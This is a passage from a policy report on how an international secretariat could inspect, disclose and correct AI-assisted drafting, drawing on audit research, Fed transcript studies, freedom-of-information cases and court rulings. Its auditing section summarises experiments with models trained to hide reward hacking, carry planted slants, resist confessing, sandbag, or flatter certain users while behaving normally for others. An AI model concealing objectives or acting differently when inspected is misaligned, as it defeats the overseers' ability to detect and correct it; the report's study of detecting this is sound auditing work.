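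The JIU already has one. The organisations it inspects share its costs. In 2025 the World Food Programme paid 22 per cent and UNICEF 16.4 per cent, and neither could switch to a more lenient inspectorate after a bad report. But a body under review can still contribute money directly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) asked for a review of its own governance and agreed to contribute $65,000 towards a consultant and travel. That may be harmless when the governing body has asked for the review and the sum is public. It would look worse if an AI supplier paid for the inspection of its own model.

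A supplier's own assurances are useful mainly as claims for someone else to check. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work. Members of the public don't have this conflict of interest, and they can find faults. Outside researchers found the dead links in the EU cybersecurity agency's reports, for example. But they needed only the published text, which doesn't reveal most faults in the drafting process.

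### What each level of access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the case for deep access before most of the experiments on it were done. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued that auditors get a limited and sometimes misleading picture from black-box access, which means sending a model inputs and reading its answers. The paper called for letting auditors examine and modify the model itself and see how the developer had built it. The table applies the levels of access to the submissions example.

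| Access | What an inspector could find | What could still go unnoticed | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | False claims and omissions | Whether the model or a person caused them | Nobody, if the synthesis and the submissions are public |
| Logs | The missing annex, the standing instructions, the edit to "opposes" | AI use outside the gateway | The secretariat |
| Black-box access | Different treatment of two states, or a change of model | A slant that appears only with inputs nobody tries | The secretariat, and the supplier if it has withdrawn the version |
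| Model internals | A mismatch in an exact replay, or concepts linked to a state's name | Patterns that nobody yet knows how to read | The supplier |
| Training data | Documents that taught the model a slant | A slant spread thinly over a vast collection | The supplier, and perhaps the data's owners |

Inspectors can resolve most complaints about a synthesis using only its outputs and logs. For example, they can find out who changed paragraph 44 from the log alone. Deeper access matters when a state suspects that the model itself is biased towards a rival, and the supplier or someone who tampered with the training might have hidden that bias.

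### Experiments with hidden behaviour

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to find something hidden in a model by planting it themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. This supports Casper's argument only weakly, because there were just four teams, and because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

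Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 and trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a delegation might fear. The investigator, a fairly small Claude model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

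| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, with control over how each answer begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, with the model also writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, with the model also continuing raw text outside any conversation | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI system wrote a wide range of prompts for the investigator. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often failed to use them. For example, it never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

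None of these techniques requires access to the model's internals. Tools that do were less successful. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, made little difference on some others, and reduced it slightly on models with the strongest training against confession. They did help in particular cases, such as a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that shows which concepts are active inside the model, and in 15 with either of two black-box techniques.

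A secretariat needs more than a chat window, because the successful techniques need control over the raw text that enters the model. Many commercial services do not offer this, so the contract should require it. *AuditBench* also tested only certain kinds of secret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) dealt with models that deliberately underperform, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough there. That experiment had only one auditing team and ten models, too few to give a reliable detection rate. Some methods that looked promising emerged only after the researchers knew which models were underperforming, which made detection much easier.

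One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treat everybody else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this with chat alone, and no tool for examining the model's internals helped. When it could have the model write the user's messages, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model, because the invented users kept introducing themselves as Anthropic staff. A model could similarly behave well for inspectors and differently for drafters. Inspectors should therefore run some of their tests through an ordinary staff account, with the secretariat's usual instructions and nothing in the prompt that suggests an inspection.

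### How much a clean result is worth

These rates also help to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a delegation thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hidden slant, and that the inspectors would find one 58 per cent of the time. Suppose too that they can rule out every false lead. If they find nothing, the chance that a slant is there is

0.05 × 0.42 ÷ (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02,

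or about 2 per cent. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was only 22.2 per cent. At that rate, a clean result would lower the delegation's estimate from 5 to just under 4 per cent. Stronger investigators may do better now, though the models they examine have become more capable as well.

Inspectors can also report faults that do not exist. An investigator that makes ten guesses will usually get at least nine wrong, and in a real audit nobody knows which one to keep. Some tools also create false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered a model's internal numbers to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Before reporting a suspicion, inspectors should confirm it by changing the input, as with the swapped state names.

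### Suppliers' secrets and states' distrust

Suppliers have serious reasons to refuse deep access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the supplier's safeguards, and thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. An inspector nominated by a rival government is an obvious risk. A supplier could also argue that selling the secretariat a summarising service does not entitle 190 states to examine the company's most valuable asset.

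States can reply that the supplier controls any access short of the weights. With black-box access, the supplier runs the model and could give inspectors a cleaner version than the one it sold. A state that suspects the supplier of serving its home government will not take the supplier's word that the two versions are the same.

Both sides describe a real risk, so much depends on whether a few trusted people can inspect on everyone else's behalf. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The inspectors would work in a secure room, on machines they cannot copy from, and take away only their conclusions. They would still have to confirm that the machine holds the model that served the secretariat, either by attestation or by replaying logged calls on it. Brundage and colleagues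 also mention using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. This would mostly leave the problem unsolved for states that distrust each other, because somebody would then have to audit the summariser.

The inspection team should include experts from states that distrust one another, so that its findings also convince people who never enter the secure room. If an American and a Chinese expert sign the same finding about the model, a third state has good reason to believe it, since the two are unlikely to conspire in the supplier's favour. The supplier should be able to object to an individual for stated security reasons, but not to exclude a whole region. Any expert should be free to add a dissent. A joint team could still deadlock, but the other states would then at least learn what the experts disagree about.

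A shared test set needs less trust than either. Each group of states writes test passages and keeps them secret until the day of the test. It publishes their hash beforehand, so nobody can replace a passage after seeing the results. The inspector runs all the passages together. The name-swapping test described earlier needs almost 500 passages, so each of the UN's five regional groups could contribute 100. The supplier sees the passages once they pass through its service and could train on them, so the next test needs new ones.

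### Whether small states could use these arrangements

If inspection requires a machine-learning engineer and a flight to San Francisco, perhaps only twenty governments can use their right to inspect in practice. A two-person delegation will not enter a secure room, and may not have time to read a technical report in the week before a conference.

The shared test set suits a small delegation best, because the delegation can take a few passages from its own past submissions, which it knows better than anyone, and needs no hardware. A joint team also works if regional groups fill the seats and the institution pays travel and salaries. Otherwise, only the richer members of each group will nominate anyone. Each expert should answer questions from every member of the group, including those that did not support the appointment. One adviser whom all the small delegations can consult during the conference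 would probably help them more than twenty additional seats on the inspection team.

Every delegation should receive the main findings at the same time, in the official languages, on one page that lists the affected paragraphs. If the inspectors brief large delegations on Monday and publish a translated report on Friday, the other delegations negotiate for four days without knowing which paragraphs are unreliable.

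### Outside auditing of AI companies

At the end of 2025, a secretariat could seldom rely on a supplier's existing audit instead of having the model inspected. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary customer's access, under confidential contracts, and depended on the companies' goodwill for that access and sometimes for money. The companies' reports sometimes did not name the evaluators. The exceptions included a review by METR, a research non-profit, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

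Institutions that want to rely on such audits need to know how thorough they were. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and assess how soon each would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, some internal documents | Possible; early pilots complete |
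| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to internals, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and management | Not yet feasible |

They recommend level 1 for leading AI models in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at either level may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Mutually suspicious states would want level 4, which is supposed to detect active deception and give "treaty-grade" confirmation, but nobody knew how to provide it.

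Even a good audit of the supplier would cover only part of what a secretariat needs to know. It might examine the supplier's flagship product but miss the version the secretariat uses, or become invalid when the supplier changes a filter or a hidden instruction. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An audit of the supplier also cannot show that the secretariat's own software dropped the annex to submission 137.

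### Inspecting the system once and each document briefly

Fully inspecting every document would be unaffordable, but much of the work does not need repeating. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that each US government agency keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of every AI system it uses in its decisions. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, and a sufficiently important change to a model would require a new procedure. This approach would also suit international institutions. Because one evaluation of a system can serve many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

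An international institution has no court to reward it for having its AI system inspected, but delegations can play a similar role by giving more weight to a synthesis from an inspected system. They should not defer to such a synthesis too much, because inspecting the model would not have caught the change in paragraph 44, where a staff member softened the wording.

For the submissions example, this suggests a thorough inspection of each new model version and a short one of each synthesis. The thorough inspection would include the name-swapping test, whose 1,000 summaries would take about 33 hours to read at two minutes each. The short inspection could check 60 claims in ten hours, at ten minutes each. It could also compare the log with the supplier's bill and a set of replays, which might take another day. One specialist could finish the short inspection within a week.

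The institution's external auditor should lead, because states have already accepted it and it has rights of access. It should hire the specialists it lacks. The mandate might read:

> The external auditor leads the inspection, unless it comes from the supplier's home country or a state that disputes the synthesis, in which case another audit office takes its place. The auditor hires two specialists in testing language models, who disclose all work for AI companies in the past three years and accept none from this supplier for two years afterwards. Each regional group may name one expert, who sees the same evidence on the same terms of confidentiality and may add a dissent. The institution's regular budget pays all fees and travel at rates fixed in advance, with no contribution from the supplier or individual states. Within two working days of a request, the secretariat provides the 240 submissions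 as it received them, the log of all 300 calls, the full history of edits and an ordinary staff account. The supplier replays up to 100 calls of the inspectors' choice, discloses its hidden instructions, and lists every change it made to the model during drafting. It also lets the inspectors control the start of an answer and submit raw text. If the tests reveal a slant that the inspectors cannot explain, the supplier gives them access to the model's internals in a secure room and searches its training data for terms they choose. The inspectors test each new model version before the secretariat uses it, with passages from all regional groups, and check each synthesis before negotiations on it begin. All delegations receive the findings at the same time, in a report that lists everything the inspectors asked for and did not get.

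## Deciding what to publish and what to keep confidential

In the submissions example, inspectors can read the whole log, but a delegation that receives only their findings has to trust that they are right. If the secretariat published the log, anyone could check how paragraph 44 was drafted, but they could also read everything else staff had typed while drafting. Suppose a staff member had asked the model, "Which of the eleven opponents might accept a target if it came with funding?" That is a sensible question for a drafter, but the answer could weaken those states' negotiating position if the other side read it before the talks.

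Logs can also hold personal data, such as the name of a villager who complained about a mine, and ideas that drafters tried out and later dropped. The usual argument against publication is that people will stop trying out ideas if they expect strangers to read them. The best evidence on this comes from a central bank whose officials unexpectedly learned that their private discussions would become public.

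### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the minutes were the only surviving record. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, they learned that the archives held typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish these transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended the policy to new meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

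Fed chair Alan Greenspan had told Congress that publication would be a "major mistake" and that "the tentative posing of new ideas would likely disappear", according to LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017). Meade and Stasavage tested this on 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They looked at disagreement voiced in discussion because formal votes were nearly always close to unanimous. After 1993, members were less likely to challenge Greenspan. Meade and Stasavage concluded that publicity had hindered free debate and might have let the chair's views dominate.

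*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) examined the same years but also looked for benefits. It followed the 19 people who were members when the news broke, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members give views on the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal on interest rates and have to improvise more.

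| Average change per member after the news | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% |
| Statements made | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke for longer but less often, and asked fewer questions. Part of the drop may come from editing, because the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

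The economy also changed during those years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have less established reputations and should react more strongly to publicity. In the policy discussion, newcomers cut back their questions more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, and the difference was 52 per cent of the earlier average. They also became relatively less likely to dissent. In the economic discussion, they cited more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests better preparation. The result for numbers is less secure, because the researchers found a gap of almost the same size when they pretended the change had happened in October 1990, although that gap was not statistically significant.

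Newcomers also gained influence, in that other members, including Greenspan, later talked more about the topics newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues infer that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but they do not claim that monetary policy improved.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) addresses that question with a statistical model of how members vote, using data from 1970 to 2008. It found that publicity reduced dissent but raised the overall chance that a member recommended the right policy. Recommendations got better in recessions and worse in booms. According to the model, the main reason is that members suppressed their own leanings to look competent and unbiased. The "right" policy is an estimate from the model, so this is weaker evidence than the changes in what members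 said, but it is still a reason not to treat a fall in dissent as proof of worse decisions.

The Bank of England's rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared explanations on another. As a compromise, the Bank committed in 2015 to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Kevin Warsh, whose review led to that arrangement, argued for something similar at the Fed in an interview reported in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026). He has since become the Fed's chair and, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*, declined in June 2026 to say which practices would change. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Reuters that suspicions grow as soon as people learn that a discussion isn't being recorded.

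### How far this carries over to AI logs

A drafter who types questions while thinking is in much the same position as a Fed member in the policy discussion. If drafters expected publication, they might ask the model fewer questions, including useful ones such as "Does the annex contradict this summary?" But the effect at the Fed seems to have come from members' concern for their personal reputations, so identifying drafters by role instead of by name in a published log should reduce the pressure to conform, and probably also some of the incentive to prepare.

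A more important difference is that Fed members could hardly avoid the tape recorder, although some talked to the chair privately beforehand. A drafter can avoid the log by using a chatbot on a personal phone. Publishing too much might therefore leave the secretariat with an incomplete log, which is worse for an auditor than a bland one because the missing parts are hard to notice.

Most of the log in the submissions example, however, consists of 240 summarising calls, which are unlike a debate because they all use the same request and standing instructions. The submissions themselves are often already public. Staff wrote the instructions in advance, much as the Bank of England's rate-setters write their second-day statements, and would probably write them more carefully if they expected delegations to read them. So the Fed evidence favours publishing these calls early and holding back chats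 in which staff explored ideas. It does not show how long to hold them back, because none of these studies compared different delays, though Fed committee members changed their behaviour even with a five-year delay.

### A minister's prompts

In January 2025 the magazine New Scientist asked for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, under the Freedom of Information Act. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that the account mixed personal and official chats, and that the Act covers only the official ones. Separating them would have taken more than 24 hours of work, exceeding the legal cost limit of £600. But the department suggested requesting a plain-text copy of just the official prompts and answers. The magazine did so the same day and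 received the text four weeks later.

DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on and which of them had the most listeners, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what "digital inclusion" means (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. The text would be of little use to an auditor because it omits the dates, the model version and what Kyle did with the answers. Metadata about the chats was in a separate file, which the department had said would cost too much to convert.

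In May 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information in most of the UK, published *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. According to this guidance, when staff use AI for work, the Freedom of Information Act covers the prompts and the output as long as the public authority holds a record of them. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it. The authority should also move official material into its own records system and set a retention period. It cannot withhold an AI-generated answer just because the answer is wrong, but it should explain its doubts to the applicant.

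Broader requests had failed in the spring of 2025, before this guidance. One person asked for the chatbot records of all UK ministers. DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025) replied that finding out what the department held would exceed the cost limit, and suggested naming one minister, one chatbot and a range of dates. When someone asked for the prompts of four other ministers in the department, DSIT (2025) called the request "vexatious", a legal term that can simply mean too much work. It said there was a lot of material, with passages it would want to withhold scattered throughout.

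That refusal is hard to assess. On the same day, DSIT (2025) told another applicant that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. Both replies could be true if the ministers had used a different AI tool, since only the refused request covered other tools. But the refusal refers to an email that the applicant had not asked about, so the department may have copied part of the refusal from another case. The Scottish Government answered a similar request by saying that it held no such records, because its ministers said they did not use language models for government business.

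The refusals had more to do with how authorities store chats than with whether the public has a right to them. An institution could quickly answer a request for the 300 calls behind one synthesis if its log linked every call to its document and kept private chats out. Because an international secretariat has immunity, its member states would have to create the public's right of access.

### EU rules and disappearing messages

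The EU has had such a right since 2001 under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public access to documents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The regulation defines a document by its content, whatever the medium, so a stored prompt about official business would probably count. An institution must answer within 15 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases, and if it does not, the applicant can ask it to reconsider. It may refuse if disclosure would harm, for example, international relations or somebody's privacy. It may also refuse if disclosure would seriously undermine its internal deliberations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. These exceptions would cover many of the prompts that drafters would most want to keep confidential.

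The right of access to a document is of little use once the document has been deleted. In January 2024 the French President sent the Commission President a message on the messaging app Signal about the EU's trade talks with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. A request for the message reached the Commission's register within three days. The Commission took 15 months to answer, then said it no longer had the message because Signal had deleted it automatically. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, dated 3 June 2026, found maladministration.

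That finding concerned how the Commission handled the request. The Ombudsman did not rule on the use of disappearing messages, because the Commission's internal rules on them were before the EU's General Court. Anjinho could not establish whether Signal had deleted the message before or after the request arrived, because the Commission refused, for security reasons, to reveal how long messages lasted. She suggested the Commission preserve any document as soon as somebody requests it, and keep messages between its members and national leaders or ministers for a reasonable time. She asked for a reply by 3 September.

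AI chats can disappear in the same way when users of GPT@EC delete their history. The Commission's rules on records would not necessarily prevent this, because staff need to register a document only if it contains important information that is not short-lived, or may require follow-up. The Commission argued that the French President's message failed this test because it repeated a known position. A drafter could argue that a chat about how to soften "opposes" also fails it, even though the resulting wording is now in paragraph 44. A better test for AI chats is whether they affected an official document.

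Preserving chats on request would also come too late. Staff edited paragraph 44 on 16 and 17 April 2027, and delegates could not ask about it until they had seen the synthesis. If chats vanished after a week, none would be left by then, so the secretariat has to log them from the start.

When an institution says it does not hold a document, EU courts presume this is true unless the applicant produces evidence to the contrary. A delegation could use a published hash of the log, together with the declared number of calls, to show that the records had existed. The secretariat would then have to explain what had happened to them.

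### Ways of disclosing less than everything

An institution can publish a declaration and a hash of the log immediately, and the log some years later. The hash would expose any change made to the log in the meantime, but it does not stop the institution from losing the log. States may also have adopted the text long before the log appears. Later leaders can withdraw the promise to publish, as the debate at the Fed shows. To guard against this, the secretariat could deposit a copy with a second organisation, instructed to publish it on a fixed date unless the inspectors object.

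Releasing the log only to member states would not reliably keep it confidential. If each of 190 delegations had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 85 per cent. The secretariat should therefore assume that anything it sends to every delegation will become public. Restricted release would also prevent the civil-society groups among the 240 participants from officially checking how the model had treated their submissions, and a delegation with thirty analysts would get far more out of 300 entries than a delegation of two.

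Redaction works well when the sensitive parts are easy to find. When they are not, finding them can take so long that the request is refused, as happened with the four ministers' prompts. Even at five minutes an entry, checking 300 entries would take 25 hours, an hour more than the UK's limit. Redaction can also fail to hide what it is meant to. If staff black out a state's name but leave "French original, 31 pages, 12-page annex", anyone with access to the submissions can work out which state it is. Staff may also be tempted to redact what embarrasses them.

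A redacted entry also no longer matches its published hash, so readers cannot tell whether staff removed a name or rewrote the whole entry. The software should hash each field separately, each with its own random number, and calculate the entry's hash from the results. When staff withhold a field, they supply its hash instead. Readers can then confirm that the fields they see are original and identify which ones are missing.

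The fourth option is for an inspector to read the log and certify it without disclosing anything. The certificate's value depends on which questions the inspector asks. An inspector might confirm that one model produced all 300 answers but not ask why account 0388 changed "opposes". Delegations could submit their own questions, but a series of narrow ones can reveal the log's contents. A delegation might ask whether any prompt mentions its rival, then whether that prompt mentions funding, then whether it mentions a sum. The inspector should accept only a few questions from each delegation, and publish the questions and answers together. Even so, a state that distrusts the inspector will not accept the certificate.

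### Personal data in the log

The log contains data about the staff who use the model and about people named in the documents. The two groups need different protection.

The log could expose staff to surveillance. Entry 137 shows that account 0412 was at work at 09:42, and 300 such entries show how fast somebody works. If managers used this in performance reviews, drafters would have a good reason to use AI on their phones instead. The secretariat should forbid that use in writing. It should also replace account numbers with roles in any version it releases, and keep the list that links accounts to people in a separate file that only the inspectors and a few named officials can open.

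People named in a submission usually do not know that a log exists. One of them may ask the secretariat to delete their name, perhaps because they now face threats at home. If each field is hashed separately, staff can delete the passage and its random number and leave only the hash, from which nobody could recover the name. Auditors can still verify the rest of the entry but can no longer read that passage, so staff should record the date and reason for the deletion in a new entry. The simplest protection is to remove names before the first model call wherever the summary does not need them.

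### A release schedule for the submissions example

Suppose the secretariat issues the synthesis on 3 May 2027, negotiations begin on 7 June, and states adopt a text on 18 June. The gateway has logged the 300 calls used to produce the synthesis, as well as chats in which staff explored ideas they did not use.

| Date | What the secretariat releases | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | The declaration, the hash of the log, and the 300 calls with their settings and standing instructions, minus personal data and confidential passages | Everyone |
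| 3 May 2027 | Edits to the description of a participant's position, with reasons | That participant |
| 18 June 2027 | All edits, with roles instead of names | Everyone |
| 18 June 2028 | Exploratory chats, after redaction | Everyone |
| 18 June 2030 | Nothing more. It deletes the contents of the log, except entries under complaint, and keeps the hashes | – |

Inspectors can read everything from the first day. The log is kept for three years after adoption, so every release has to come well before that period ends. Otherwise an institution could promise to publish after five years, delete the log after three, and publish nothing without breaking either rule.

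The secretariat can publish the 300 calls immediately because they contain little that anyone wrote in confidence. The one drawback is that participants who know the standing instructions can tailor their next submissions to them, for instance by repeating a phrase that the model is instructed to look for. The secretariat should therefore publish the instructions only after submissions have closed, and revise them before the next round.

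Edits are more sensitive, because they show staff making judgements about states. The state that made submission 137 learns on 3 May that someone softened its position, and has five weeks to object. But a state that likes the softer wording will not complain, and its opponents cannot see the edit until after adoption, so the inspectors need to look for such cases.

Exploratory chats stay closed for another year so that drafters can think freely during the talks. Some positions will still be sensitive then, so a state could ask to keep a particular passage closed for one more year. The inspectors, not the secretariat, should decide, and they should publish the number of passages they withhold. They should also check samples of the exploratory chats against the synthesis. If an answer from a chat ended up in the text, that chat should have been released with the calls on 3 May.

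### What delegations can keep private

None of this should apply to a delegation that uses AI to prepare its own position. Its prompts might include the lowest sum it would accept, and publishing them would reveal that figure to the other side. Others can judge the resulting proposal without seeing the prompts, and a named delegate is accountable for it.

A delegation's own country may still require disclosure. The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers a minister's official prompts but exempts information that would harm international relations. Mason Hayes & Curran's *ChatGPT and Freedom of Information* explains that Irish law can cover official records even in private accounts or on private devices, and the same principle would probably apply to AI chats. Delegates from countries with such laws should therefore assume that using a personal account does not keep a work-related prompt private.

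The boundary is less clear when the institution supplies the tool. If delegates sent their questions through the secretariat's gateway, the secretariat would hold the negotiating secrets of every state that used it. Storing no questions, as NegotiateCOP does, would avoid this, but a delegate misled by the tool would have no record of the exchange. A better design would encrypt each delegation's log with a key that only the delegation holds. The secretariat could still count the delegation's calls for billing, and the delegation could choose to show an entry to an inspector.

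Delegates also sometimes work for everyone, for example when two of them lead a part of the talks and draft the text for it. The secretariat should log AI use in that role on the same terms as staff use. Such a delegate should have a second account for this work. With one account for both roles, somebody would have to separate the state's secrets from the institution's records line by line, as with Kyle's chat history.

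## Acting when an audit finds a fault

Suppose the inspectors confirm that the state behind submission 137 opposes a binding target, and that account 0388 was wrong to write "has reservations about". The secretariat can restore "opposes" in a minute. But if delegations have already spent a week negotiating from the softer wording, some may have made offers they would otherwise have held back, and correcting paragraph 44 won't withdraw those offers. The right response therefore depends on both how bad a fault is and what people have done because of it.

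### Five responses

| Response | Finding that would justify it | In the submissions example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the text | An isolated error that nobody has acted on | A delegate notices the error in paragraph 44 before negotiations begin |
| Give the text less weight | Signs of many errors, or no way to establish how the text came about | Three of 60 sampled claims are wrong, or part of the log is missing |
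| Reopen the discussion | Delegations relied on the fault when they negotiated | States dropped a proposal because the synthesis left out nine of its supporters |
| Annul the decision | The decision depends on the fault, or the people responsible for deciding left the judgement to AI | The adopted text rests on "broad support" that the submissions do not contain |
| Suspend the system | A fault that could recur in other documents | The name-swapping test reveals a slant that nobody can explain |

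A correction should give the old and the new wording, reach every delegation at the same time, and extend to any passage that depends on the error, such as the count of eleven opponents. If an inspector finds three wrong claims in a sample of 60, then at that rate about 27 of the 540 unchecked claims are wrong too. Staff should check the rest, and until they have, delegations should look up any claim that matters to them.

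Suspending a system affects every document it helps to write, but suspension may well be the first step. The secretariat can stop using the system for a week while it looks for the cause of the fault, and then resume. Annulling a decision is much harder to undo, so states should first know what happened.

### An award with invented authorities

An arbitrator is a private judge chosen by the parties to a dispute, and courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award. Quebec's Superior Court overturned one on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (Sheehan, 2026). A care provider had claimed about $1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but no residents. The arbitrator had dismissed the claim as too late because the contract allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, and the notice came almost three years after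 the health authority's final refusal.

The arbitrator cited an academic article, three court decisions and another arbitral award to show that such time limits are valid. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and SOQUIJ, which publishes Quebec's legal decisions, confirmed that the other award did not exist. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan answered that a civil court only has to find that a fact is more likely than not. Because the arbitrator had relied on no other authorities, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his power to decide and failed to review the result.

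The arbitrator may well have reached the right result. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a comparable notice clause, and Quebec courts cannot annul an award for a legal mistake anyway. He annulled this one because the parties had chosen the arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his judgement. To decide whether a breach justifies annulment, Sheehan considered how serious it was, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. An award in which AI played a minimal part, or erred on a minor point, might stand.

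The weakest step is inferring from the invented authorities that the arbitrator delegated the decision. The false references show that nobody checked them, but the arbitrator might still have concluded by himself that the claim was late and only then asked a chatbot for authorities. A log of the prompts and their times would have helped to settle this.

Annulment also meant a long delay for the side that won it. The provider first asked for the money in August 2021, and more than four and a half years later it had to begin again with a new arbitrator. The harm could be greater for an international conference, because states that annul a compromise may not manage to reach another. They should therefore annul only the parts that depend on the fault, if the rest still makes sense without them.

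### Expert evidence that lost its weight

A court can also keep a document but rely on it less. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About* (2026) describes how England's Family Court did this in Cornwall Council v M and F. The council wanted care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote expert reports. Her first report did not mention AI. She later said that Microsoft's Copilot had helped her organise information and draft the report, and that she had reviewed, amended and verified all its content.

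But two of her later reports contained Copilot's remarks about the draft, including one that described the version as shorter and more likely to withstand cross-examination. In court she said that AI had generated one entire report from her notes, though the conclusions were hers.

The judge had no serious objection to the expert using AI for transcription, spelling and grammar. But AI had also produced the analysis, structure and headings of a report that the court had to treat as her own, and the report did not sound like her. Her evidence also lacked rigour more generally, and the court felt unable to place significant weight on it. It was unclear whether some other faults came from AI or from her notes. A log that included the notes would have made this clear, since a mistake already in the notes must have been hers.

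Giving a document less weight is sensible when it is doubtful but not worthless. The court accepted, for instance, that the source material behind the report was the expert's own. Delegations can treat a doubtful synthesis the same way, using it to find the relevant submissions but not as evidence of what they contain. In another case, the Law Gazette reports, a High Court judge gave no weight to AI-generated information about whether a mother could claim benefits in New Zealand. Mosby describes a US expert who had cross-checked calculations with Copilot but could not name its sources, explain how it had reached its answers or recall the prompts, which a saved chat would have preserved.

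### A tool that nobody could question

In *David Abbott & Ors v Ministry of Defence*, Garnham (2026) had to decide how to diagnose hearing loss caused by military noise. Over 10,000 claims by former members of the British armed forces depended on the answer. One proposed method was MLP(18), a machine-learning tool that classifies a person's hearing-test results as positive or negative. Brian Moore, the professor who developed it, agreed under questioning that its output was a "black box". Neither a surgeon nor a judge could find out why a particular person had tested positive.

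Garnham held that it would be "a complete dereliction of duty" for a judge to accept such a diagnosis, unless evidence showed the method to be entirely reliable in every case. It would also make an appeal almost impossible, because the higher court could not test the reasoning either.

Garnham's second reason for distrusting the tool was its training data. Moore had trained it to tell British military claimants from Germans with no known exposure to intense sound, but nobody had established that noise had damaged the claimants' hearing. When Moore pointed out that the tool identified 98 per cent of the exposed group, Garnham objected that this argument assumed what it was supposed to prove. The tool was also unsuitable for women and for men outside the ages of 29 to 60.

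Garnham's standard, applied literally, would also exclude language models, because nobody can fully explain how one arrives at a sentence. But a delegate can check "the state opposes a binding target" against submission 137 without knowing why the model wrote it. A diagnosis from MLP(18) had no source text to check it against, so users had to rely on the tool. International bodies should apply the strict standard to outputs that have no source text, such as a score that ranks countries by how well they keep a treaty. If nobody can explain the score or confirm it by another method, the body should not base a decision on it.

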